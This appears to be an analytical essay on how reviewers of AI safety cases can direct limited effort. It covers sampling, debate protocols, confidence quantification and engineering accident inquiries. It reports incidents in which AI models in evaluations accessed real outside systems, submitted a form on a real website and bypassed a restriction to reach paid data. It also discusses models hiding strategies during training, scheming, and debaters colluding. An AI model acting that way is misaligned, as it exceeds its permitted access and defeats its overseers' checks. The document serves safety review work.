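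The firms also ask for more confidence where the risk is higher, from 33–50% for low-risk balances to 90–95% for the most serious risks. To compare sample sizes, the FRC gave every firm the same problem: a balance of £31.5 million, an error threshold of £1.2 million, a serious risk and no other evidence. The firms' calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. The 3/*n* rule gives nearly the same answer. An error of £1.2 million is 3.8% of the balance, and ruling out a rate of 3.8% with 95% confidence takes 3/0.038, or about 79 clean items.

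Auditors can take a smaller sample if they already have other evidence, for example from testing the company's own controls. The FRC found the most problems here. Some teams overestimated the assurance they had from other work, so they examined too few items to reach a conclusion, and they seldom recorded their reasons. Others entered "random" in the sample calculator but picked items haphazardly, meaning without any system but while trying to avoid bias. A reviewer of an AI safety case could easily make the first mistake by reading fewer transcripts because the developer's own monitoring is supposed to be good.

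The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects auditors in a similar way. Its inspectors generally choose which audits to review by both risk and random selection, and the firm under inspection has no influence over the choice.

Reviewers of an AI safety case would examine the threat list and the assumption of consistent behaviour individually. Scoring decisions, test transcripts and monitoring alerts are numerous and similar enough to sample.

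### How Britain's nuclear regulator samples a safety case

Dallas writes that it is seldom possible or necessary to assess a whole submission. ONR inspectors can work from samples partly because the company running the site, not the inspector, is responsible for controlling the hazards. They begin with a broad review of the main claims and arguments. They then take most of their samples from areas that are highly significant, new or uncertain, and some from less significant areas.

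Their most distinctive technique is the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through several levels of references to the technical basis of a claim. In an AI safety case, an inspector might take one sentence claiming that a model cannot carry out a certain attack and trace it to the summary score, the individual test runs, the scoring rules and the set-up of the machines.

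When inspectors compare the paperwork with the plant, three or four samples are generally enough. The inspector should choose them. If there is an overriding reason for the company to choose, the inspector has to make sure it can't pick favourable ones. Dallas advises inspectors who are short of time to take fewer samples rather than examine each one less thoroughly.

Even if inspectors drew the four samples at random, clean results would only show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 53%. The method makes more sense as a way to find widespread weaknesses. If a bad procedure has affected half the case, four random samples will all miss it only 6% of the time, but if 5% of the components have unrelated faults, all four will miss them 81% of the time.

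According to Dallas, a weakness found in a sample is "most unlikely to be an isolated case", so the inspector should pursue it in detail and probably take further samples to see how far it extends. These take less time than the first samples because they need only cover that weakness.

A simple calculation supports the advice. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer is careful, with faults in 2% of components, and a 20% chance that it is careless, with faults in 40%. If the first randomly chosen component is faulty, the probability that the developer is careless rises to

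0.20 × 0.40 / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

The reviewer should now expect about a third of the other components to be faulty, compared with about a tenth before, so it would be a mistake to let the developer correct the one fault and then continue the review as planned. A clean first component would have lowered the probability of carelessness only from 0.20 to 0.13.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

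*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's first search for test runs in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search covered 141,006 runs and found six such runs, from three incidents. A random sample of 300 would have had only a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs. With faults this rare, having an AI agent search the whole collection was a better plan than sampling it.

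The search was weak because it covered only the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests were connected. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic was therefore relying on its beliefs about access to find cases where those beliefs were wrong. Even if reviewers had read every transcript on the list, they could not have found the fourth incident, because its transcript was not included.

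Sampling the bills a company recorded won't reveal unpaid bills it left out of its accounts, so under PCAOB guidance auditors might look at the payments it made afterwards. *ISA 240 (Revised)* likewise requires auditors to get evidence that a list of accounting entries is complete. For AI tests, a reviewer could start from network logs, or try to reach the internet from inside each test environment, regardless of its documentation. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the routes to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. Sampling environments would also have been more efficient than sampling transcripts, because the same partner had built the tests in all four incidents.

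The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and relied much less on beliefs about the tests, because Anthropic included many unrelated to cybersecurity. It still depended on a first scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

A random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the scan did not flag could test how well it recognised those signs. If a sample of 3,000 were all clean, up to about 470,000 of the rest might still contain something the scan missed. Lowering that limit below 1,000 would take about 1.4 million clean transcripts. That is too many for people to read, but it would add only about 15% to the number Claude had already reviewed. The result would still depend on Claude recognising incidents, and it would not cover transcripts outside the 481 million.

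Anthropic reported in September that the wider search had found no other case of similar or worse severity. This did not rule out milder cases, and in October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions that the company considered significantly less severe, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. A reviewer who relies on such a search therefore needs to know how serious a case had to be for the searchers to report it.

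## Letting an informed opponent choose what is examined

Random checks discourage neglect, but they don't use what people already know about a safety case. The engineers who ran the tests may know which ones went badly, and an experienced red team may know which safeguards usually fail. If these people gain by exposing a weakness, a reviewer can let them choose a component to challenge, then examine that component instead of the whole case.

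An informed opponent could greatly reduce the time a review takes. In the four-component example, checking the threat list (T), oversight (M), the recorded scores (S) and the model's full effort in the tests (E) takes 45.5 days. If an opponent knows of every fault that would make the case fail and reports only real ones, the reviewer has to confirm only the faults the opponent names. Usually there are none, so this takes 2.7 days on average and is worth 0.517, as much as perfect information. An opponent who finds half of these faults is worth 0.26. That is less than the 0.40 from spending 20 days on T, but in most cases the reviewer would still have all 20 days left.

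### How a debate narrows to one step

AI researchers have developed this idea furthest. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, with each rewarded for beating the other. They meant this as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

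In one of their examples, Alice overstates how many prime numbers there are below one million. Bob asks for her counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two add up to her total, at least one must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

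A dispute over a safety case could narrow in the same way. Suppose a developer claims that the test evidence is good:

| Round | The developer's two supporting claims | The opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scores are correct; the model performed at its full ability | Full ability |
| 2 | The model was trying; it had the tools it needed | Tools |
| 3 | The tools match those attackers use; they worked during the tests | Whether they worked |

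The judge checks the test logs to see whether the tools worked. Three rounds of two claims each can reach any of eight steps at the bottom of the argument, and the judge reads six short claims and examines one step. Ten rounds could reach any of 1,024 steps, and the judge would read 20 claims and still examine only one step.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. One debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to an error. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 steps. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability. A reviewer would also need much longer to understand a claim about an AI model than to read a bit.

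That assumption matters because the judge treats everything the opponent doesn't dispute as agreed. An opponent who picks the right branch 90% of the time in each of ten rounds reaches the flaw only 35% of the time, though examining one of the 1,024 steps at random would find it just 0.1% of the time.

Irving and colleagues' only experiment compared informed choice with random choice. A program acting as judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 74.4% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Its accuracy reached 88.9% when the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance, but the judge then had to choose between two digits instead of ten.

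### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and repeat the process. Eventually, they are either defending something true or have made enough plausible false claims to support a wrong answer. Neither side knows which claims are false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

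Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below a chosen number and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to know which.

A reviewer with a long safety case can face the same problem even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a case has 500 steps, all of them necessary, and each is independently sound with probability 0.999. Any step the reviewer examines will almost certainly be sound, yet the probability that all 500 are sound is only 0.61. If the reviewer examines 50 steps and finds them all sound, that probability rises to 0.64. To reach 0.95, the reviewer would have to examine 449 and find no flaws.

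An opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. For example, a similar model may have caused harm in use. Suppose the reviewer thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flaw. Checking fifty steps and finding no flaw lowers the probability of a flaw only from 0.50 to 0.47. That isn't enough evidence to dismiss the opponent's warning, but someone could give the same warning about any long argument, including a sound one.

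Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust such an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. The argument has to be short, or robust enough to survive a few errors. If overturning the 500-step case required 25 flawed steps, a random sample of 50 steps would include at least one of them 93% of the time. A developer can therefore make a case easier to review by giving it independent lines of support, even though this adds steps.

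### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side could win with realistic computing power. But the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce.

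Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
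4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what remains.

The prover scores by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In most rounds, the protocol measures an error by comparing the estimator's earlier probability with the one implied by its new probabilities. In the last round, it measures the error against the human's judgement.

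Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, and the estimator never has to locate the flaw.

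But an estimator can also defeat a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its subclaims, so the prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, regardless of how the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

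Clymer and colleagues' inability argument needs all six of its conditions. If each condition is wrong with probability 0.05 and no two fail together, the argument fails with probability 0.30, so ρ is 6. In the four-component example, ρ is only 2 because the case can't fail unless T or M does. Prover-estimator debate saves substantial work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so the theorem offers no such saving for an inability argument like this one.

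Under the theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument, made of subclaims it can answer correctly, is guaranteed a minimum average score whatever the estimator does. The theorem also shows that for every prover, including a dishonest one, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score according to how often its answers are right. This second result doesn't require stability. Without a stable argument, the method may reject a true conclusion, but it doesn't reward the prover for false ones. That suits safety cases, where the developer has to show that the system is safe.

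The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about 260,000 for six. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

The theorem concerns average scores over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any one debate. A board deciding whether to release a model has one question to answer, and a method that is right on average may still give it the wrong answer. The theorem also assumes that the human's final judgements are correct.

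The theorem's history supports the case for informed critics. The first version had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers, now among the paper's authors, found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out for AISI how a developer might use debate training to argue that a model is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

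- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well;
- an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers;
- its error rate stays low in use, because the training continues;
- the agent can't cause unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. The agent might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that the training can't reinforce them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. They also leave the evidence for stability blank, and expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts. These gaps are a good place for a reviewer of such a case to start. The last claim restricts the sketch to settings where serious harm would take many bad actions, so the sketch doesn't cover a model that could cause a catastrophe with one or two.

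### What the experiments found

A reviewer who hears only from the developer is in what debate researchers call consultancy, where one advocate tries to convince a judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which AI advocates argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed with stronger advocates more often and so became less accurate. With human advocates, many of the judges' errors happened because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Most developers are presumably more honest than an advocate assigned to the wrong answer, but these results are a reason not to rely on a well-written case alone.

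Adding an opponent helps human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than guessing between the two possible answers, while hearing from a single advocate produced no improvement. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

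Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. A reviewer can reduce the risk by asking both sides for claims that can be checked against records.

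*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most useful results for dividing effort. One model answered coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

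For a reviewer with little time, this suggests getting one good critique and spending the remaining days checking it. Five pairings are too few to be sure of this, and the judges could see the whole problem. In a safety review, the developer often has information that the critic lacks, so the developer's reply may be more useful than replies were in these experiments.

### Human opponents

People can use the same approach without AI debaters. A reviewer sends the developer written challenges, the developer answers with evidence, and the reviewer pursues the answers that seem weakest. METR and Anthropic have had exchanges like this. Alternatively, the developer can pay an in-house team to attack the case.

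An in-house team usually sees more and can start earlier. Challenging the design during development can expose weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's assumptions, but they may depend on the developer for access.

Limited access is a serious problem for this method. Irving and colleagues point out that two sides can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody shows the coin. Similarly, if an outside opponent suspects that the tools failed during a test but the developer won't release the logs, the judge can't settle the dispute. Irving and colleagues also want debaters of similar ability, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. AI debaters can be copies of the same model, but a developer usually has far more staff, time and data than its critics. The reviewer can compensate by giving the opponent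 direct access to records and counting an unanswered challenge against the developer.

Adding a second opponent helps less if the two share blind spots. Suppose each finds 60% of fatal faults. If they miss faults independently, they will both miss 16%. But if 30% of the faults are in an area that neither would think to examine, the second opponent reduces the share missed only from 40% to 31%. The reviewer would do better to choose a second opponent with different training and methods, even if that person is somewhat less skilled.

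An opponent who depends on the developer may also hold back. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters can gain together, they may collude instead of exposing each other's errors. An in-house team has a similar conflict of interest if its bonuses depend on releasing the model on time. Paying only for confirmed faults would remove that conflict but would be expensive. In the four-component example, the case has a 13% chance of failing, so an opponent who would find an existing fault half the time has a 6.5% chance of being paid. Ten days of searching would be worthwhile only if the payment for a confirmed fault were at least 155 days' wages. A salary plus a bonus for serious faults is more practical, provided that someone other than the team responsible for the release sets both.

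An opponent's failure to find a fatal fault is limited evidence that a case holds. If the opponent would find half of all fatal faults, finding none raises the probability that the example's case holds from 0.87 to 0.93. To raise it to 0.999, the opponent would have to be able to find 99.3% of them. An opponent can quickly give a reviewer good grounds to reject a case, but approving one at these stakes would require evidence that the opponent's detection rate is that high, and nobody has shown this for a human or AI opponent.

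## Whether reviewers can put usable probabilities on the components

A reviewer who ranks checks by their value of information needs a probability for every component. The four-component example used invented probabilities of 0.90 for the threat list (T), 0.85 for oversight (M), 0.98 for the recorded scores (S) and 0.80 for the model's full effort in the tests (E). In a real review, someone has to estimate these probabilities and then combine them, and critics think both steps are unreliable.

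### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

The most detailed criticism comes from *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), in which two NASA researchers examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, which lets a reviewer record uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. One took weighted averages.

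Most of the proposals offered a single worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, to make sure they understood the method, and then altered it. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame the results on misuse of the method. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no worked example that could be reproduced and the third's example was unsuitable for building variants.

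One counterexample concerns a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. Suppose a system has 21 hazards. The developer offers a formal proof that each of the first 20 has been eliminated, and a fault analysis and test results to show that the last is very rare. The reviewer scores how far each piece of evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, and the three scores add up to 1. Each proof gets 0.80 for sufficiency. The method combines the two pieces of evidence on the last hazard into a sufficiency of 0.815, then averages over the hazards:

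(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that proof doesn't show what it was meant to. Its sufficiency drops to 0.05, and the average becomes

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The method's proposers reject an argument if its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes, although nobody has shown that hazard 20 is under control.

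Six of the 12 methods let good evidence for one claim hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them can make the result too low. Twenty proofs at 0.80 and one score of 0.815 multiply to less than 0.01, even when nothing has gone wrong. Graydon and Holloway found a method that behaved much like this, giving very low confidence in a system although the reviewer had high confidence or better in the handling of all 20 hazards.

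In one method, lowering confidence in the hazard list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A reviewer using that method would see little reason to check the list, even though it was the most valuable component to check in the four-component example.

These counterexamples count against particular ways of combining numbers. The four-component example doesn't average anything, so good evidence elsewhere can't hide a failure of T. Graydon and Holloway's other objection, that nobody has a trustworthy source for the inputs, does apply to it. Some industries record how often their equipment fails, but there are no comparable records of how often a given kind of evidence supports a false claim.

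Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical evidence. One was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, where people who assessed the same argument twice typically gave a second answer 0.6 to 1 step away from their first on the rating scale. The researchers also tested the method on the same answers they had used to tune it. For the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody checked whether it did.

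In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that reviewers should establish that an argument is sound before calculating anything. The failed proof would then stop the review until the developer repaired the case, so it could not be hidden in an average. For the hazard list, they would multiply 90% confidence in the handling of the hazards by confidence that the list is complete. The result is 89.9% if the second figure is 99.9%, and 0.09% if it is 0.1%. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences all the way up an argument, because the result for the top claim was always very low. They still think numbers can help people compare arguments and examine how effort is allocated within an argument.

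This answers the counterexamples well, but it is less useful to a reviewer who is short of time. The reviewer has to judge every step and deal with every defeater before calculating, and by then has already made most decisions about effort. A reviewer could instead read the reasoning quickly and use rough numbers to choose which evidence to investigate, but might then miss the failed proof, and the defence against the NASA counterexamples depends on finding it.

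### Asking language models for the numbers

Barrett and colleagues' method for ranking defeaters requires a probability for each one. They tried getting these probabilities from AI for eight defeaters in a published cyber misuse safety case.

They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their 50 experts were all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had stayed steady.

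Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The instances also tended to be wrong on the questions where they disagreed most, though the evidence for this was borderline. If the pattern holds, disagreement could help a reviewer decide where to look.

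They then ran the panel ten times on each defeater:

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut the system down | 67% | 6 |
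| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 |
| The developer can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

The estimates are fairly repeatable, but repeatability is a weak test of accuracy. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method would be perfectly repeatable if it always reported medium confidence. Fifty copies of one model probably share most of their errors, and running them again won't reveal those errors.

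The figures are also of little use for ranking the defeaters, because seven of the eight lie between 62% and 73%. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, a single run would reverse the third and fourth about 44% of the time. The panel separated only one defeater from the other seven. That defeater is about language models deceiving their testers, and a language model is a questionable source for an estimate of it. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and may forecast better, but success on general forecasting questions would still be indirect evidence that they can judge the parts of a safety case.

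Barrett and colleagues would use such figures to compare versions of an argument or explore "what if" questions, but wouldn't rely on the absolute value for the top claim. For now, they expect human experts to make the estimates, perhaps with help from AI. Practitioners may still be reluctant. In interviews they cite with 19 practitioners, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

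Human reviewers had a similar experience. Two members of the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case used Assurance 2.0's confirmation measures to weigh the test results. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". The team recommends it if time permits. This supports asking the questions behind the probabilities, but it is little help to someone who needs the probabilities themselves to plan a review.

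### When two lines of support share a weakness

Even good figures for the separate components can mislead a reviewer who combines them as if they were independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this with an idealised safety system that is claimed to fail less than once in a thousand times it is needed. One argument for the claim relies on testing, in which an "oracle" decides whether each output is correct, and the other relies on a proof that the system meets its specification.

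Both lines depend on the specification, even though they look very different. If the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing, and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. In one fairly plausible example, Littlewood and Wright found that adding the second line reduced the doubt to a third. They also found that adding a second line can lower confidence, even when that line is completely successful.

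A smaller version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how both results can arise. In this version, the oracle is right only if the specification is right, and a wrong specification always produces an unsafe system.

| Situation | Initial probability | Chance that tests show no failures | Chance that the proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification right, system safe | 0.80 | 1 | 0.9 |
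| Specification right, system unsafe | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Specification wrong, system unsafe | 0.10 | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the tests show no failures. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of that result gives 0.80, 0.01 and 0.10. The probability that the system is safe is then

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.88

A successful proof without any tests would give

0.72 / (0.72 + 0 + 0.09) ≈ 0.89

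Someone who treated the proof and the tests as independent would multiply the two doubts, 0.12 and 0.11, and conclude that the system is safe with a probability of about 0.99. The correct probability given both is still 0.89, because the proof has already ruled out the second situation and the tests can't distinguish the first from the third. All the remaining doubt is about the specification, which neither the proof nor the tests can check.

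Now suppose that a correct specification is complicated, so a proof succeeds only half the time even when the system is safe. A wrong specification leaves out the awkward cases, so the proof still succeeds 90% of the time. After clean tests and a successful proof, the probability that the system is safe is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0 + 0.09) ≈ 0.82

That is lower than the 0.88 from the tests alone. The proof's success provides some reassurance, but it also suggests that the specification was too easy to meet, which lowers confidence by more. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals happen when experts judge real systems.

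In an AI safety case, an incomplete list of threats could have the same effect as the wrong specification if the developer uses it to design both the tests and the monitoring. A reviewer with a good figure for each should therefore check what the two have in common before counting them as separate reasons for confidence.

### Whether rough figures are enough

Decision analysts can reply that a ranking doesn't need accurate probabilities. If T is worth five times as much as anything else, it should stay at the top even if every figure is somewhat wrong.

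We can test this on the four-component example by halving and doubling each component's chance of failing, one at a time. We keep the payoffs and check lengths the same (20 days for T, 15 for M, half a day for S and 10 for E). The middle columns show the value of perfect knowledge of each component.

| Chance of failure changed | T | M | S | E | Order by value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.071 | 0.0035 | 0.035 | T, S, M, E |
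| T: 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0 | 0 | T, M |
| T: 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | T |
| M: 0.15 to 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 | T, M |
| M: 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.017 | 0.17 | S, T, E, M |
| S: 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0.0018 | 0.035 | T, M, then S and E equal |
| S: 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.0070 | 0.035 | T, S, M, E |
| E: 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0047 | 0.0035 | 0.018 | T, S, E, M |
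| E: 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0035 | 0.070 | T, M, then S and E equal |

T has the highest total value in every row and the highest value per day in all but one, where the half-day check of S ranks higher. The full order stays the same under only one of the eight changes, and S and E sometimes lose all their value because neither alone can change the decision any more. This reviewer can therefore use rough figures to decide to start with T, but not to choose what to check after it.

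The result is weaker if several figures are wrong at once. Halving or doubling each of the four chances gives 16 combinations. T has the highest total value in 14 of them and the highest value per day in 12. In the worst combination for T, the threat list is half as likely to fail as the reviewer thought, and the other three components are twice as likely. A reviewer with 20 days who followed the original ranking would then check T and gain 0.20, when checking M would have gained 0.38.

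A shared cause of failure can distort the ranking just as much, even when each separate estimate is correct. If oversight fails only when the model also held back in the tests, T drops from first to third, behind M and E. A reviewer with an hour to improve the estimates would probably gain more from asking which components could fail together than from debating whether M should be 0.85 or 0.80.

Rough figures are much less useful for deciding whether to approve the system. If the limit on the chance that the case fails is one in a thousand, the system could be deployed at an estimate of 0.0008 but not at twice that. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty with a far lower standard, 95% confidence. The part of their cyberattack argument that they worked through needs seven probabilities, and each would have to be about 99.3% to meet that standard, since 0.993 to the seventh power is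 about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for a new technology, and this was only a small part of the full case.

### Forecasts that reviewers could score

Reviewers could test their probabilities by first writing down, for each component, the chance that a specified check will find a serious fault. Someone who hasn't seen these forecasts would then carry out the checks, and the reviewers would score their forecasts against the results.

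Graydon and Holloway suggested a related test of whether systems with higher assessed confidence later have fewer accidents. But accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential, so the test could take many years. Reviewers could make dozens of forecasts about components in a single review and score them within weeks.

Good calibration alone would not be enough. Suppose several reviews cover 200 components, of which 20 turn out to be faulty. One reviewer gives every component a 10% chance of a fault. A second gives 50 components a 30% chance, and 15 of those are faulty. The second reviewer gives the other 150 about a 3% chance, and five of those are faulty. Both reviewers are well calibrated, but the first reviewer's figures don't help a team decide where to look. A team using the second reviewer's figures could examine a quarter of the components and find three-quarters of the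 faults.

A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0. Lower is better. The first reviewer scores 0.090 and the second 0.077. Despite this small gap, using the second reviewer's probabilities to choose 50 components to examine would find 15 faults, compared with an average of five if the 50 were chosen at random.

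The people running the test would have to examine a random sample of the components the forecasters considered safe, since otherwise nobody would learn whether those low probabilities were right. They should also ask the forecasters how likely the review is to find a fatal fault in something the written case doesn't mention. If the forecasts were repeatedly more accurate, on cases new to the forecasters, than giving every component the same probability, reviewers would have good reason to rank their checks by value of information. Otherwise, the probabilities wouldn't help reviewers choose what to check.

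## Where the decisive fault lay in engineering disasters

Until reviewers have scored forecasts of that kind, the best evidence of where decisive faults lie comes from accident inquiries. Investigators know which fault destroyed the system, so they can check the records to see whether anyone had examined it. If most decisive faults lie in components that the safety case lists, reviewers should rank those components or examine them all, but if most lie in what the case takes for granted, reviewers should start there.

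The inquiries into the losses of an RAF Nimrod, an Ariane 5 rocket, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant describe varied faults, although engineers often cite all of these losses as examples of a false assumption that nobody checked. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a different kind of case, because engineers had studied the faulty part for years and argued about it the night before the launch.

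### Nimrod XV230

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay next to a fuel tank and ignited on a very hot air duct. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* blamed three design decisions: the original duct of about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment of about 1989.

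The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the review called the work "archaeological" because staff searched for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, rather than looking for gaps.

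The flying record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The refuelling equipment had been permanent for only about 15 years when the team finished the safety case. By the 3/*n* rule, 15 years without a fire of this kind gives 95% confidence only that the fleet would have such fires less often than about once every five years.

BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard as H73, but nobody had to defend the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. The company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

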